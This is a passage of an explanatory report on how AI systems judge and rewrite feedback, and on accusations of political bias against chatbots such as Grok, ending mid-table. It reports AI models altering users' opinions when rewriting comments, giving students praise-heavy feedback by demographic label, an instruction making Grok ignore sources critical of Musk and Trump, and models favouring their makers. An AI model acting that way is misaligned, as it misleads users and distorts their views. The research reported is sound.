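When the forum's agent changes "This plan is rubbish" to "I have some concerns about this plan", the comment becomes more polite, but the council learns nothing more. "You counted the traffic in August, when the schools were shut, so count it again in term time" would be far more useful, although some people would find it abrupt. Whether it is also the most constructive of the three depends on how much courtesy matters relative to other qualities.

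### What different settings ask for

Definitions of constructive feedback mostly draw on five features: it is specific, gives reasons, suggests something the receiver can do, is courteous, and takes other views seriously. Which of these matter most depends on the setting.

*Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews definitions of constructive feedback. In academic peer review and student evaluations, it means respectful criticism with suggestions for improvement. Teachers also have to protect the learner's confidence. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) cites research showing that students can become discouraged when feedback implies that nobody trusts them to improve. For work, the closest definition is based on results, such as whether a team performs better after a disagreement, so even a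 rude remark could count as constructive if it fixed the problem.

Political arguments often have no draft to improve, so researchers who study them look for common ground, new solutions, or relevant points backed by evidence. Openness to other views also matters more here than in reviewing a proof, where a reviewer who finds a mistake doesn't need to balance it against the opposite opinion.

In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024), three to ten raters judged whether each comment made "specific or well-reasoned points" without disrespect or provocation. The comment's label was the share of raters who said yes. This definition doesn't require a suggestion, but it rules out disrespect, so a rude comment doesn't qualify even if it contains an excellent suggestion.

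### Working out a score

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a rule that lets good content make up for bad manners. PRISM is a benchmark for comparing AI and human reviews of machine-learning papers. A language model splits each review into single comments and gives every comment 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five dimensions:

- actionability, meaning clear guidance that the authors could carry out
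- specificity, such as pointing to a particular section or equation
- justification by reasoning or evidence
- a proposed solution
- a professional and encouraging tone

The comment's score is the total divided by 10, and the review's score is the average over its comments.

Suppose one resident writes, "This traffic assessment is a disgrace. You counted in August, when the schools were shut. Count the school junction again in October." Another writes, "Thank you for all your work. The traffic figures seem a little low, perhaps because of the season, so another count might help." A judge might score them like this:

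| | Blunt comment | Courteous comment |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 2 | 1 |
| Specificity | 2 | 1 |
| Justification | 2 | 1 |
| Solution | 2 | 1 |
| Tone | 0 | 2 |
| Score with equal weights | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 |
| Score if tone counts double | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 |

With equal weights, the blunt comment wins easily. If tone counts double, the maximum rises to 12 and the two comments tie. If tone counts more than double, the courteous comment wins. The right weight depends on how much a harsh word matters to the people involved, which the comments alone don't show.

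Choosing equal weights gives content four-fifths of the points, and a comment that proposes a fix will often score on both actionability and solution. Openness to other views earns no points, which suits peer review better than a town forum. An operator could also require a minimum level of civility instead of weighting it, so that useful detail could not make up for abuse.

On this scale, human reviewers averaged 0.556, and DeepReview, the best of five AI systems, averaged 0.636. The humans were specific (1.73 out of 2) but seldom proposed solutions (0.43). The AI judge that assigned these scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had a chance-corrected agreement with senior researchers of between 0.12 and 0.49 across the five dimensions. Agreement within one point is a weak test on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, because a judge that always answered 1 would meet it every time. Phan and colleagues are nonetheless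 reassured that Gemini and the researchers were within one point of each other at least 87% of the time.

### Why blunt criticism can be a sign of respect

One explanation of why people weigh tone differently is Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1978 theory of politeness. People want others to approve of them and not to impose on them, and the theory calls these wants "face". Criticism threatens face, and the size of the threat depends on how well the two people know each other, which of them has more power, and how much their culture sees that kind of remark as an imposition. The greater the threat, the more the speaker has to soften the criticism.

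Culture mainly affects the last of these. Blum-Kulka's *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* quotes Brown and Levinson's example of a society with a norm of sincerity, where honest disapproval threatens face less than it would elsewhere. A critic there has less to soften, and heavy softening may even do harm if it makes the listener think the critic is hiding something.

The best-known case is *dugri*, the straight talk that many Israelis admire. In Dekel and Katriel's interview, the ethnographer Tamar Katriel says its bluntness is a sign of courage and sincerity. A column in The JC calls it a kind of compliment to the person addressed. Katriel explains in *Talking Straight* that members of the culture share an understanding that makes the words less harsh, while outsiders often hear only rudeness. *The metapragmatics of direct utterances* compares dugri with an indirect style that Arabic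 speakers call *musayra*.

These accounts explain how one sentence can be respectful in one place and insulting in another, but they are much weaker evidence that whole nations differ in how they take criticism. Blum-Kulka found that Hebrew and English speakers agreed that the most polite way to ask for something was a conventional indirect request, such as "Could you move your car?" *Interpretive Constructs in Contrast* found more similarities than differences in how speakers of Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic use and judge flattery, despite the two communities' reputations for opposite styles.

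Other studies do find differences. In *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, Ogiermann uses English, German, Polish and Russian requests to argue that the link between indirectness and politeness varies across cultures. According to *Culture-specific concepts of politeness* (2011), Korean speakers regard some statements of what the speaker wants as direct but still polite. But these studies, like Blum-Kulka's, are about requests, and people who accept direct requests may not accept direct criticism.

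Some apparent differences in manners may be differences in what words mean. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) asked 23 British and 26 American participants how strongly a speaker meant phrases such as "very helpful" or "kind of boring". The British participants took "very" as stronger than the Americans did, and "quite" as weaker, but only when "quite" was used with negative words. The two groups did not reliably differ on "slightly", "kind of" or "extremely". If the forum's agent suggests "I'm quite concerned about the traffic", an American reader will probably hear more alarm in it than a British one.

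In a separate experiment, the two countries' ratings of how polite the phrases were matched closely. Machino and colleagues also fitted a model in which speakers choose a phrase by weighing three things:

value of a phrase = *a* × how informative it is + *b* × how kind it is − the effort of saying it

The model fit better when "quite" could have a different meaning in each country, but not when only *b*, the weight on kindness, could differ. The samples were small, and Britain and the United States are culturally close, so values may differ more between other countries. Even then, cultural values vary more within countries than between them, so an agent that sets its tone by a user's nationality will often misjudge the user.

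### The tone that models choose

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave people and three models the same scenes, in which a speaker comments on someone's performance, such as a piano recital. Each performance deserved between zero and three hearts, and the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. The models used hedging and indirect wording even where people preferred to build rapport with a compliment. When the only aim was to inform someone about a poor performance, people often chose "was bad" from a list of options, while models sometimes chose softer wording.

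Readers still preferred the models' wording to people's in 66% of comparisons, and in 72% when the aim was to be informative. But these readers were judging feedback meant for someone else, and a pianist who needs to know whether to cancel the concert might choose differently.

More hedging doesn't make a model polite in every culture. *Taarof* is a Persian custom of ritual courtesy, such as refusing an offer before accepting it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which leading models scored over 40% below native speakers where taarof was expected, because they defaulted to Western directness. A model can therefore be too indirect for one reader and too direct for another, and telling it to "be more polite" may not help the second reader.

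### Indian and American readers

Shahid and colleagues tested what people and GPT-4 consider constructive in political arguments. They took threads about homophobia and Islamophobia from Indian and American Reddit groups and had GPT-4 write replies in two styles. "Logical" replies took a position and supported it step by step. "Dialectical" replies acknowledged opposing views and looked for a middle ground. About 50 people from each country saw pairs of replies, one in each style and both on the same side of the issue. They chose the more constructive reply and gave their reasons, and GPT-4 then did the same task.

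People chose the middle-ground reply in 68% of pairs, and GPT-4 chose it in 84%. Of the reasons people gave, 23% concerned solutions, 21% logic and facts, and 18% each politeness and balance. GPT-4 favoured balance (25%) and politeness (24%), though the difference in emphasis was not large.

The logical and dialectical replies may also have differed in position, not only in style. In a published example from the Indian threads, the logical reply is a demand that Islamic society reform itself, while the dialectical reply is a call to oppose extremism and not Muslims. Both count as critical of Islam, but readers who chose the second may have preferred its milder position rather than its style.

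Shahid and colleagues found that both Americans and Indians favoured the middle ground, the Americans slightly more (73% against 65%), although earlier research had suggested that Americans would favour logical arguments. They also found no significant difference between the countries in the linguistic features of the comments people wrote. But all the participants were crowd workers reading and writing in English, and the Americans and Indians saw different threads. So the experiment can't show that Indians and Americans in general agree about what is constructive, though it doesn't support the usual contrast between East and West.

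### What happened to people's opinions

A second group of 103 people wrote their own comments. Half wrote unaided, while the others wrote a draft and had GPT-4 rewrite it following instructions they picked, such as "Use polite and respectful tone". They could accept the new version, edit it, reject it or ask for another.

New readers preferred the assisted comments to the unaided ones in 64% of pairs, and comments written entirely by GPT-4 in 74%. Shahid and colleagues report that readers were 8.51 times more likely to choose GPT-4's comment than a person's, but that calculation counts every pair twice. Counting each pair once gives odds of about 3 to 1. GPT-4's comments were also longer, which may explain part of the preference.

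Shahid and colleagues found that GPT-4's rewriting altered the writer's opinion in 12 cases (12.7%), mostly when that opinion lay somewhere between the two camps. An Indian participant wanted to protect the rights of LGBTQ people but opposed legalising same-sex marriage, and GPT-4 wrote in favour of legalising it. Another had called Muslims "hardcore", which GPT-4 replaced with "deep-seated religious commitment". Many readers would find the new phrase more acceptable, but it no longer conveyed the writer's criticism.

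Automatic checks can miss a reversed meaning. The drafts and final comments scored 0.67 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is identical, and Shahid and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could preserve what the writer meant. But such measures can rate "should be legal" and "should not be legal" as similar because they share nearly all their words. Only the writer can reliably spot the reversal, and writers accepted 62% of suggestions unchanged. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may make fewer of these mistakes.

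### Advice to 20,000 reviewers

The largest test of AI advice on feedback took place at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built an agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that read each selected review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. The agent looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which they could ignore. The reviews were selected at random, so differences between selected and unselected reviews are good evidence of the agent's effect.

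Of the reviewers who received advice, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The updated reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. Those pairs came only from reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the advice, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of advice on a typical reviewer. Across everyone selected for advice, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

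Authors' replies to the reviews were 6% longer in the advice group, and reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues see this as a sign of engagement, though longer replies could also mean there was more to dispute. The acceptance rate did not change significantly. The control group received no message, so a reminder alone to reread the review might have produced some of the updates.

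Almost all the advice was about vagueness. Nearly half of it was to make a concern about methods more specific, and none of the five main types of suggestion was about tone. The trial therefore supports advice on content but provides little evidence on whether softening a review improves it.

### Feedback that depends on who the student is

Feedback can be so courteous that it lacks substance. Tan and colleagues had four models comment on the same 600 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, adding one sentence about the student to the prompt, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student has a learning disability designation". Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less criticism than their counterparts. An essay by a student described as Black might receive the comment "Your personal story is powerful!",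 while comments to students described as white dealt more with evidence and the structure of the argument.

By PRISM's criteria, the feedback these students received would get full marks for tone but lose points for specificity and justification. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that white teachers also sometimes hold back criticism of minority students' work for fear of appearing racist.

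When students were described as English learners, the comments focused more on spelling and grammar. The 20 words most typical of this feedback made up 4.9% of the comments without the label and 8.7% with it. Tan and colleagues picked those words because they were more common with the label in these same comments, so some increase was inevitable. The words themselves are better evidence than the size of the increase. "Tense", "plural" and "apostrophe" replaced "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument". A teacher might sensibly give a new English speaker more help with grammar, but here the extra help meant fewer comments on the argument, even though the essay was the same.

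The findings on gender are less consistent. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models and found that only the GPT and Llama models changed their feedback when the prompt gave the student's gender. They describe the feedback as more controlling when the student was identified as female, and as more supportive of the student's own choices when the student was identified as male. Tan and colleagues found nearly the reverse in one respect, with students described as female receiving more tentative words such as "consider" and "may". The direction of the difference probably depends on the model and on how researchers measure tone.

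Leaving these facts out of the prompt would remove the strongest effect. When Tan and colleagues used only names typical of different groups, the changes were smaller and less consistent. But a model can still guess such facts from the writing. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o guessed from essays alone whether English was the writer's first language, and was right 75% to 87% of the time when it gave a definite answer. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had guessed correctly. The guess may not have caused the larger errors, because essays with the most obvious signs of a second language may also be the hardest to score.

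### Does everyone end up sounding the same?

Critics say that tone suggestions push everyone towards the style of an educated Western professional. Shahid and colleagues cite a study in which autocomplete suggestions moved Indian writers towards Western styles. They also cite Carstens and Friess, who argue that such tools favour highly educated people because they have had more practice at the approved kind of argument. Some participants in the writing experiment complained of "HR-sounding language". A Muslim participant replying to an Islamophobic thread accepted a neutral rewrite because they worried that their own views were too biased to be acceptable.

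The measurements only partly support the charge. Assisted comments on the same thread were no more alike in wording or meaning than unaided ones, and their vocabulary was more varied. This may be because people had to write a draft first, which autocomplete doesn't require. But the assisted comments did shift towards a more positive tone. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment rose from 0.12 in the drafts to 0.67 in the final comments, a change that comparing topics and vocabulary would not reveal.

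The comments may also have become harder to read. Shahid and colleagues count a rise in the SMOG index, from 5.9 to 14.8, as an improvement in readability. But SMOG estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, so a higher score means a harder text. The index is unreliable for comments of a few sentences, so the true change may be much smaller. Still, the rise fits the complaint about educated style better than the claim of improved readability.

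Advice about content can spread a style as well. One ICLR reviewer criticised a paper for not going beyond image classification. The agent suggested two questions to ask the authors, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for word. Ranking comments leaves their wording unchanged. *Re-Ranking News Comments* found that putting constructive and curious comments first increased perceived respect, trustworthiness and interest. But blunt comments then appear further down the page, which gives the people who write them a reason to change their style.

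Most of the measured benefits don't depend on softening the language. The ICLR agent improved reviews by asking for detail, and readers in Shahid and colleagues' experiment valued solutions and facts slightly more than politeness. The forum's agent could likewise answer "This plan is rubbish" by asking the resident which part is rubbish and what the council should do instead, without asking them to change their opinion or drop the word "rubbish".

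Accepting a rewrite takes less effort than answering a question, though, and some people want the rewrite. People took 5.2 minutes on average to finish a comment with GPT-4's help and 6.7 minutes without it. The Indian participants, most of whom were not native English speakers, were more satisfied with their assisted comments than the Americans were, and more likely to feel that the comments were their own.

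## Accusations of bias and their effect on trust

Some residents will call the forum's agent biased whatever it does, and some real biases will go unnoticed. Suppose opponents of the homes post 300 comments, supporters post 100, and the agent hides 5% of each side's comments. Opponents lose 15 comments and supporters lose five, so opponents will suspect favouritism even though a test would find equal rates. Residents can also miss a real bias because they see only their own answers. Hagar's agents changed their citations when their memory listed a user as a Republican, but a resident who received such an answer would have nothing to compare it with.

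### Why complaints from both sides prove little

In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported an experiment in which students with strong pro-Israeli or pro-Arab views watched the same American television coverage of the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side. Researchers call this the hostile media effect.

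Complaints from both sides don't show that answers are balanced, though operators sometimes conclude that they do. On a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), left-wing readers might think −2 is fair and right-wing readers might think +2 is. An answer at +1 would then seem three points too far right to the left-wing readers and one point too far left to the right-wing readers. Both groups would complain, although the answer is to the right of the midpoint between them.

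### How Americans rate the slant of answers

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw this lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in seven. The hostile media effect can't explain this agreement by itself, because it would have made Democrats see a lean to the right.

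The ratings don't show that the answers were false. Many of the questions depend on values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. One answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw a left-wing slant in it. The raters were all American. Every country in the European Union has abolished the death penalty, so Europeans might well have rated the same answer closer to the centre.

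When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers better and less biased, and trusted them more. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. But a neutral answer can still be wrong. Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society.

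Hall also reports a second round of ratings from late summer 2025, in which Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher for quality. If the same people rated slant and quality, some may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it. Raters saw Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, as leaning furthest left, although many people had accused it that year of leaning right.

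### Grok's instructions about its sources

In February 2025, users reading Grok's publicly visible system prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction and blamed an xAI employee, formerly at OpenAI, for adding it without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

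This accusation could be proved without statistics because the instruction required Grok to reject sources for what they concluded about two men, however good their evidence was. It is still uncertain how many answers the instruction changed, and only the company's own statement supports the claim that Musk was not involved.

The July 2025 dispute over Grok is harder to judge. xAI had told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Musk had earlier complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", so he and its left-wing critics were accusing it of opposite faults. After Grok posted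 antisemitic remarks the same week, xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

The new wording makes a shift to the right plausible, but users choose which answers to share, and a striking answer is weak evidence of how Grok usually responds. Only weeks later, Hall's raters judged Grok to be left-leaning from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Both findings could be correct if the version of Grok that replies on X behaves differently from the one they rated, or if Grok leans different ways on different questions.

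### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It alleges that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) leads AI models to sacrifice accuracy, and gives three examples without naming the companies. In one, a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. This matches what Gemini did in February 2024, when Google paused the feature and admitted that its attempt to show a range of people had misfired. Three examples can't show how common the problem is.

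The order covers only the models that federal agencies buy. These must be truthful and neutral tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results. Truthfulness and neutrality can conflict, because the order's description of DEI includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model would have to use the concept of unconscious bias to summarise research on it accurately.

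The Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance in December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It restates the neutrality requirement without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for at least a usage policy, a summary of the model and its tests, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, content filters, and results from tests such as matched pairs of political questions. The guidance sets no pass mark, and Hall objects that the administration has not explained how to define or measure ideological bias. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

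Agencies have since applied it in different ways. In May the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff to write the principles into contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted its own clause. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft.

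The GSA softened the final version of its policy, which mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans embedding partisan judgements, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Because there is no agreed measure of such content, a later administration could use the same wording against a model that this one considers neutral.

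The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The GSA planned to add it to its main purchasing schedule on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). On 20 October, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates that keep the original principles and told them that compliance is mandatory, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The order therefore remains in force, but its requirements for vendors depend partly on which agency is buying.

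### Grokipedia

Musk had long accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias, and in October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as an alternative. Reporters quickly found that many of its articles were close copies of Wikipedia's. Critics on the left said its articles on politics, race and gender were slanted to the right. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, responded that even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist. xAI sent reporters an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", but Musk said that Grokipedia would stop relying on Wikipedia's pages.

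Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared the two encyclopedias' citations. They found that Grokipedia far more often cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, especially in articles it had not copied from Wikipedia. Any measure of bias based on a reliability list is circular, because it relies on the judgement of the people who made the list. Here those people are Wikipedia's editors, and Musk's complaint was that they choose the wrong sources. The circularity matters less for extreme sources such as Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum that Grokipedia cited dozens of times, because few conservatives would defend citing it as balance.

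### Complaints from other countries

Outside the United States, critics have accused Grok of error at least as often as of bias. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers about 130,000 posts and documents inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ, in *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, made a similar charge about the war that began in February 2026. A wrong verdict about an air strike can help one side, but contradictory verdicts on the same event look more like unreliability than bias. To show bias, a critic would have to find that the errors favoured one side more often than the other.

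ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes replies in which Grok cited a good source, the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, but was still sometimes wrong. A reader who checked only the name of the source would have trusted the wrong replies as well as the right ones.

Other complaints were about insults. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over offensive remarks about its politicians. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, while American law protects most insults to politicians.

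### Who asks Grok, and how often it agrees with fact-checkers

On X, anyone can tag Grok or Perplexity, a rival company's bot, under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that the newer version of that paper gives a total of 1,555,275. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found that such requests made up 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges with Grok alone. Their sample covers only spring 2025 and includes other languages, and they used a model to classify each request.

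People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Users may be choosing a fact-checker by its reputed politics, but even Grok, like Perplexity, rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than those from Democratic-leaning accounts. This doesn't measure either party's honesty, because users chose which posts to question, and people in both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts.

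Renault and colleagues first compared Grok and Perplexity with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The newer version of their paper uses 188 posts. In it, Grok agreed with the professionals 57.9% of the time and they agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, so the gap fell from 9.5 points to 1.4. Part of the change may come from the version of Grok tested, since the first paper found that Grok did better when researchers queried it directly than when it replied on X. These figures don't show whether the disagreements favoured one party.

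Wack and Warren examined a random tenth of the January and February 2026 requests to Grok that used common phrases such as "is this true". Of the posts that got an answer, Grok called 40% true and 38% false, and most of the others mixed. Of its answers, 30% named a source or gave a link, 60% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. Most people who asked therefore could not see which sources Grok had relied on.

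### Chatbots limited to one side's sources

In July 2026, He, Horne and Nevo published *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, which tests whether people resist a fact-checker whose politics they don't share. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to take a left-leaning view, and the other was its right-leaning equivalent. Both also had to cite fact-checking services such as Snopes where possible.

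The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then asked a chatbot at least one question about each headline and rated their trust in the headline again. In the first study, 412 people used each bot for four headlines. In the second, 293 people picked one bot for all eight. The researchers didn't call the bots partisan, but they listed some of the outlets each one used, and coloured badges in the answers marked sources as left or right.

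When people had a choice, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Most moderates also chose the left-leaning bot. After people had used a bot, its verdict affected their trust far more than its political leaning did. The table shows the average change in trust, in points on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | First study | Second study |
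|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the bot was right, both liberals and conservatives judged headlines more accurately. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. People were somewhat harder to persuade that a false headline was true.

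Political distance mattered in one situation. Participants placed themselves and the bot on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and the researchers placed each headline on the same scale according to which party it would help. In the first study, the fitted coefficients for true headlines give

change in trust per extra step between user and bot = 0.099 − 0.051 × steps between user and headline

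For a headline one step from the user, a more distant bot did not reduce the gain in trust (+0.05 per step). For a headline four steps away, each extra step reduced the gain by about 0.1 points, so a bot three steps further away would have gained about 0.3 points less trust, which is a third of the average gain. For example, a conservative is slower to believe good news about Democrats when a left-wing bot confirms it. This caution seems sensible, since the bot's bias would favour confirming such news.

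He and colleagues found no such effect for false headlines. They didn't find it in the second study either, but most people had chosen a bot from their own side, which left few mismatches to measure.

No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from thinking again or from guessing what the researchers wanted. Neither can easily explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other. The wrong verdicts were also not assigned at random, and the bots may have erred on headlines that were already unclear. Both bots drew on the same fact-checkers, so they were probably less partisan than a bot built to mislead.

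The bots were also accurate. The left-leaning one labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. Based on the first study's averages, and counting only true-or-false verdicts, a bot would lower average trust in true headlines only if it were wrong more than about half the time (the break-even point is 0.96 ÷ (0.93 + 0.96), or 51% right). A bot could therefore raise average trust in true headlines while misleading people about one in seven of them.

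### Do hidden standards cost trust?

The public's trust in a system is at risk when people discover a hidden standard or imagine one. A standard that nobody knows about or suspects can't put anyone off, so the common argument that a system will lose trust if it hides its standards can't be literally right.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion of bias damages trust. In a preregistered experiment by Renault and colleagues, 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks from Grok or Perplexity. The fact-checks generally made people's beliefs more accurate. When participants knew that the bot was Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Participants in He and colleagues' study reacted much less to a bot's politics, perhaps because the study's bots had no famous owner and no history of scandals. A bot's reputation may therefore reduce trust more than a visible list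 of partisan sources does.

The effect on behaviour looks smaller. Wack and Warren's 10% sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,100 a day in early 2026. The newer count by Renault and colleagues works out at roughly 6,400 a day for both bots over eight months of 2025. The studies defined requests differently, so the higher figure for 2026 doesn't prove growth, but users don't appear to have left in large numbers after the disputes of 2025. In Bobek and colleagues' sample of Grok's replies, 77% of users had invoked it only once. This isn't necessarily a sign of disappointment, because someone who used Grok every week could easily appear in the sample once.

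People who ask Grok about a post also don't necessarily trust it. Wack and Warren coded about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users tag Grok only to mock the person who posted. None of these studies compares people who can see a system's standard with people who get the same answers without seeing it, which would directly test the claim about hidden standards. Experiments with explanations come closer to that comparison.

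Too much trust in AI is at least as well documented as too little. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), people who talked with a partisan chatbot tended to move towards its position, even when that position contradicted their own party's. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which merely naming AI as a source made people see less partisan bias. They suggest that many people assume machines are objective. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News complains of "misplaced confidence" in Grok among users who rarely check its polished replies.

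Some loss of trust in a biased system is therefore an improvement. People who learned in February 2025 that Grok had been instructed to skip sources critical of Musk had good reason to look elsewhere for answers about him. Users who never heard about the instruction kept relying on a filtered set of sources until xAI removed it.

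## Ways to make the standard visible and open to challenge

Anyone could read Grok's system prompt, which is how users found the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump. Residents can't read the forum agent's prompt, so someone whose comment disappears doesn't know which rule it broke, who wrote that rule or whom to ask. The forum's owner could publish the standard, let outsiders test it, allow more than one standard, or let residents appeal to a person.

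### Published rules

Some AI companies publish documents about how their models should behave. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes two of them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it doesn't want the model to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help.

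Outsiders can check behaviour against rules like these. Finke and Casper gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models made by those companies, and scored how favourably each answer treated the company concerned. On their scale, 0 means models treat their maker like any other company, and 1 would mean they always defend it and condemn its rivals. xAI's models scored 0.15. Models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI also favoured their makers, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of doing so. A user would be unlikely to notice a bias this small in ordinary conversation.

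The written rules evidently didn't prevent the lean, just as telling models to disregard outlets' names barely reduced their source preferences. The researchers found nothing published on such conflicts of interest by Google or Alibaba, whose models showed no lean. But because OpenAI and Anthropic did publish rules, critics can hold them to those rules without first agreeing on what a fair answer would be.

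Anthropic also publishes the system prompt of its own app, and *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits the company trains for. Two of these are to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and to respect traditional values alongside progressive ones. Because these traits are published, people can dispute them. However, businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect other values, so the forum's residents would also need to see the owner's prompt.

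### Reasons for each decision

Residents can't tell from a published rule against insults which of their words broke it. Explaining each removal seems to change behaviour. Goldberg and colleagues cite research on Reddit finding that automated explanations can improve users' later compliance. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook censored during the Palestine-Israel conflict, cites a finding that explanations worked about equally well whether a human or a bot wrote them. The forum's agent could therefore probably write the explanations itself.

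However, people can learn to avoid removals without trusting the moderation or thinking the rule is fair, and some may break fewer rules because they post less. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) argues that explanations could also make moderation seem fairer, but leaves this for others to test.

An advertising experiment with about 800 people suggests that transparency can reduce trust. *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance* (2026) compared opaque and transparent platforms, with and without moderation of harmful comments aimed at a brand. The table shows average trust scores.

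| | Opaque, no moderation | Opaque, moderation | Transparent, no moderation | Transparent, moderation |
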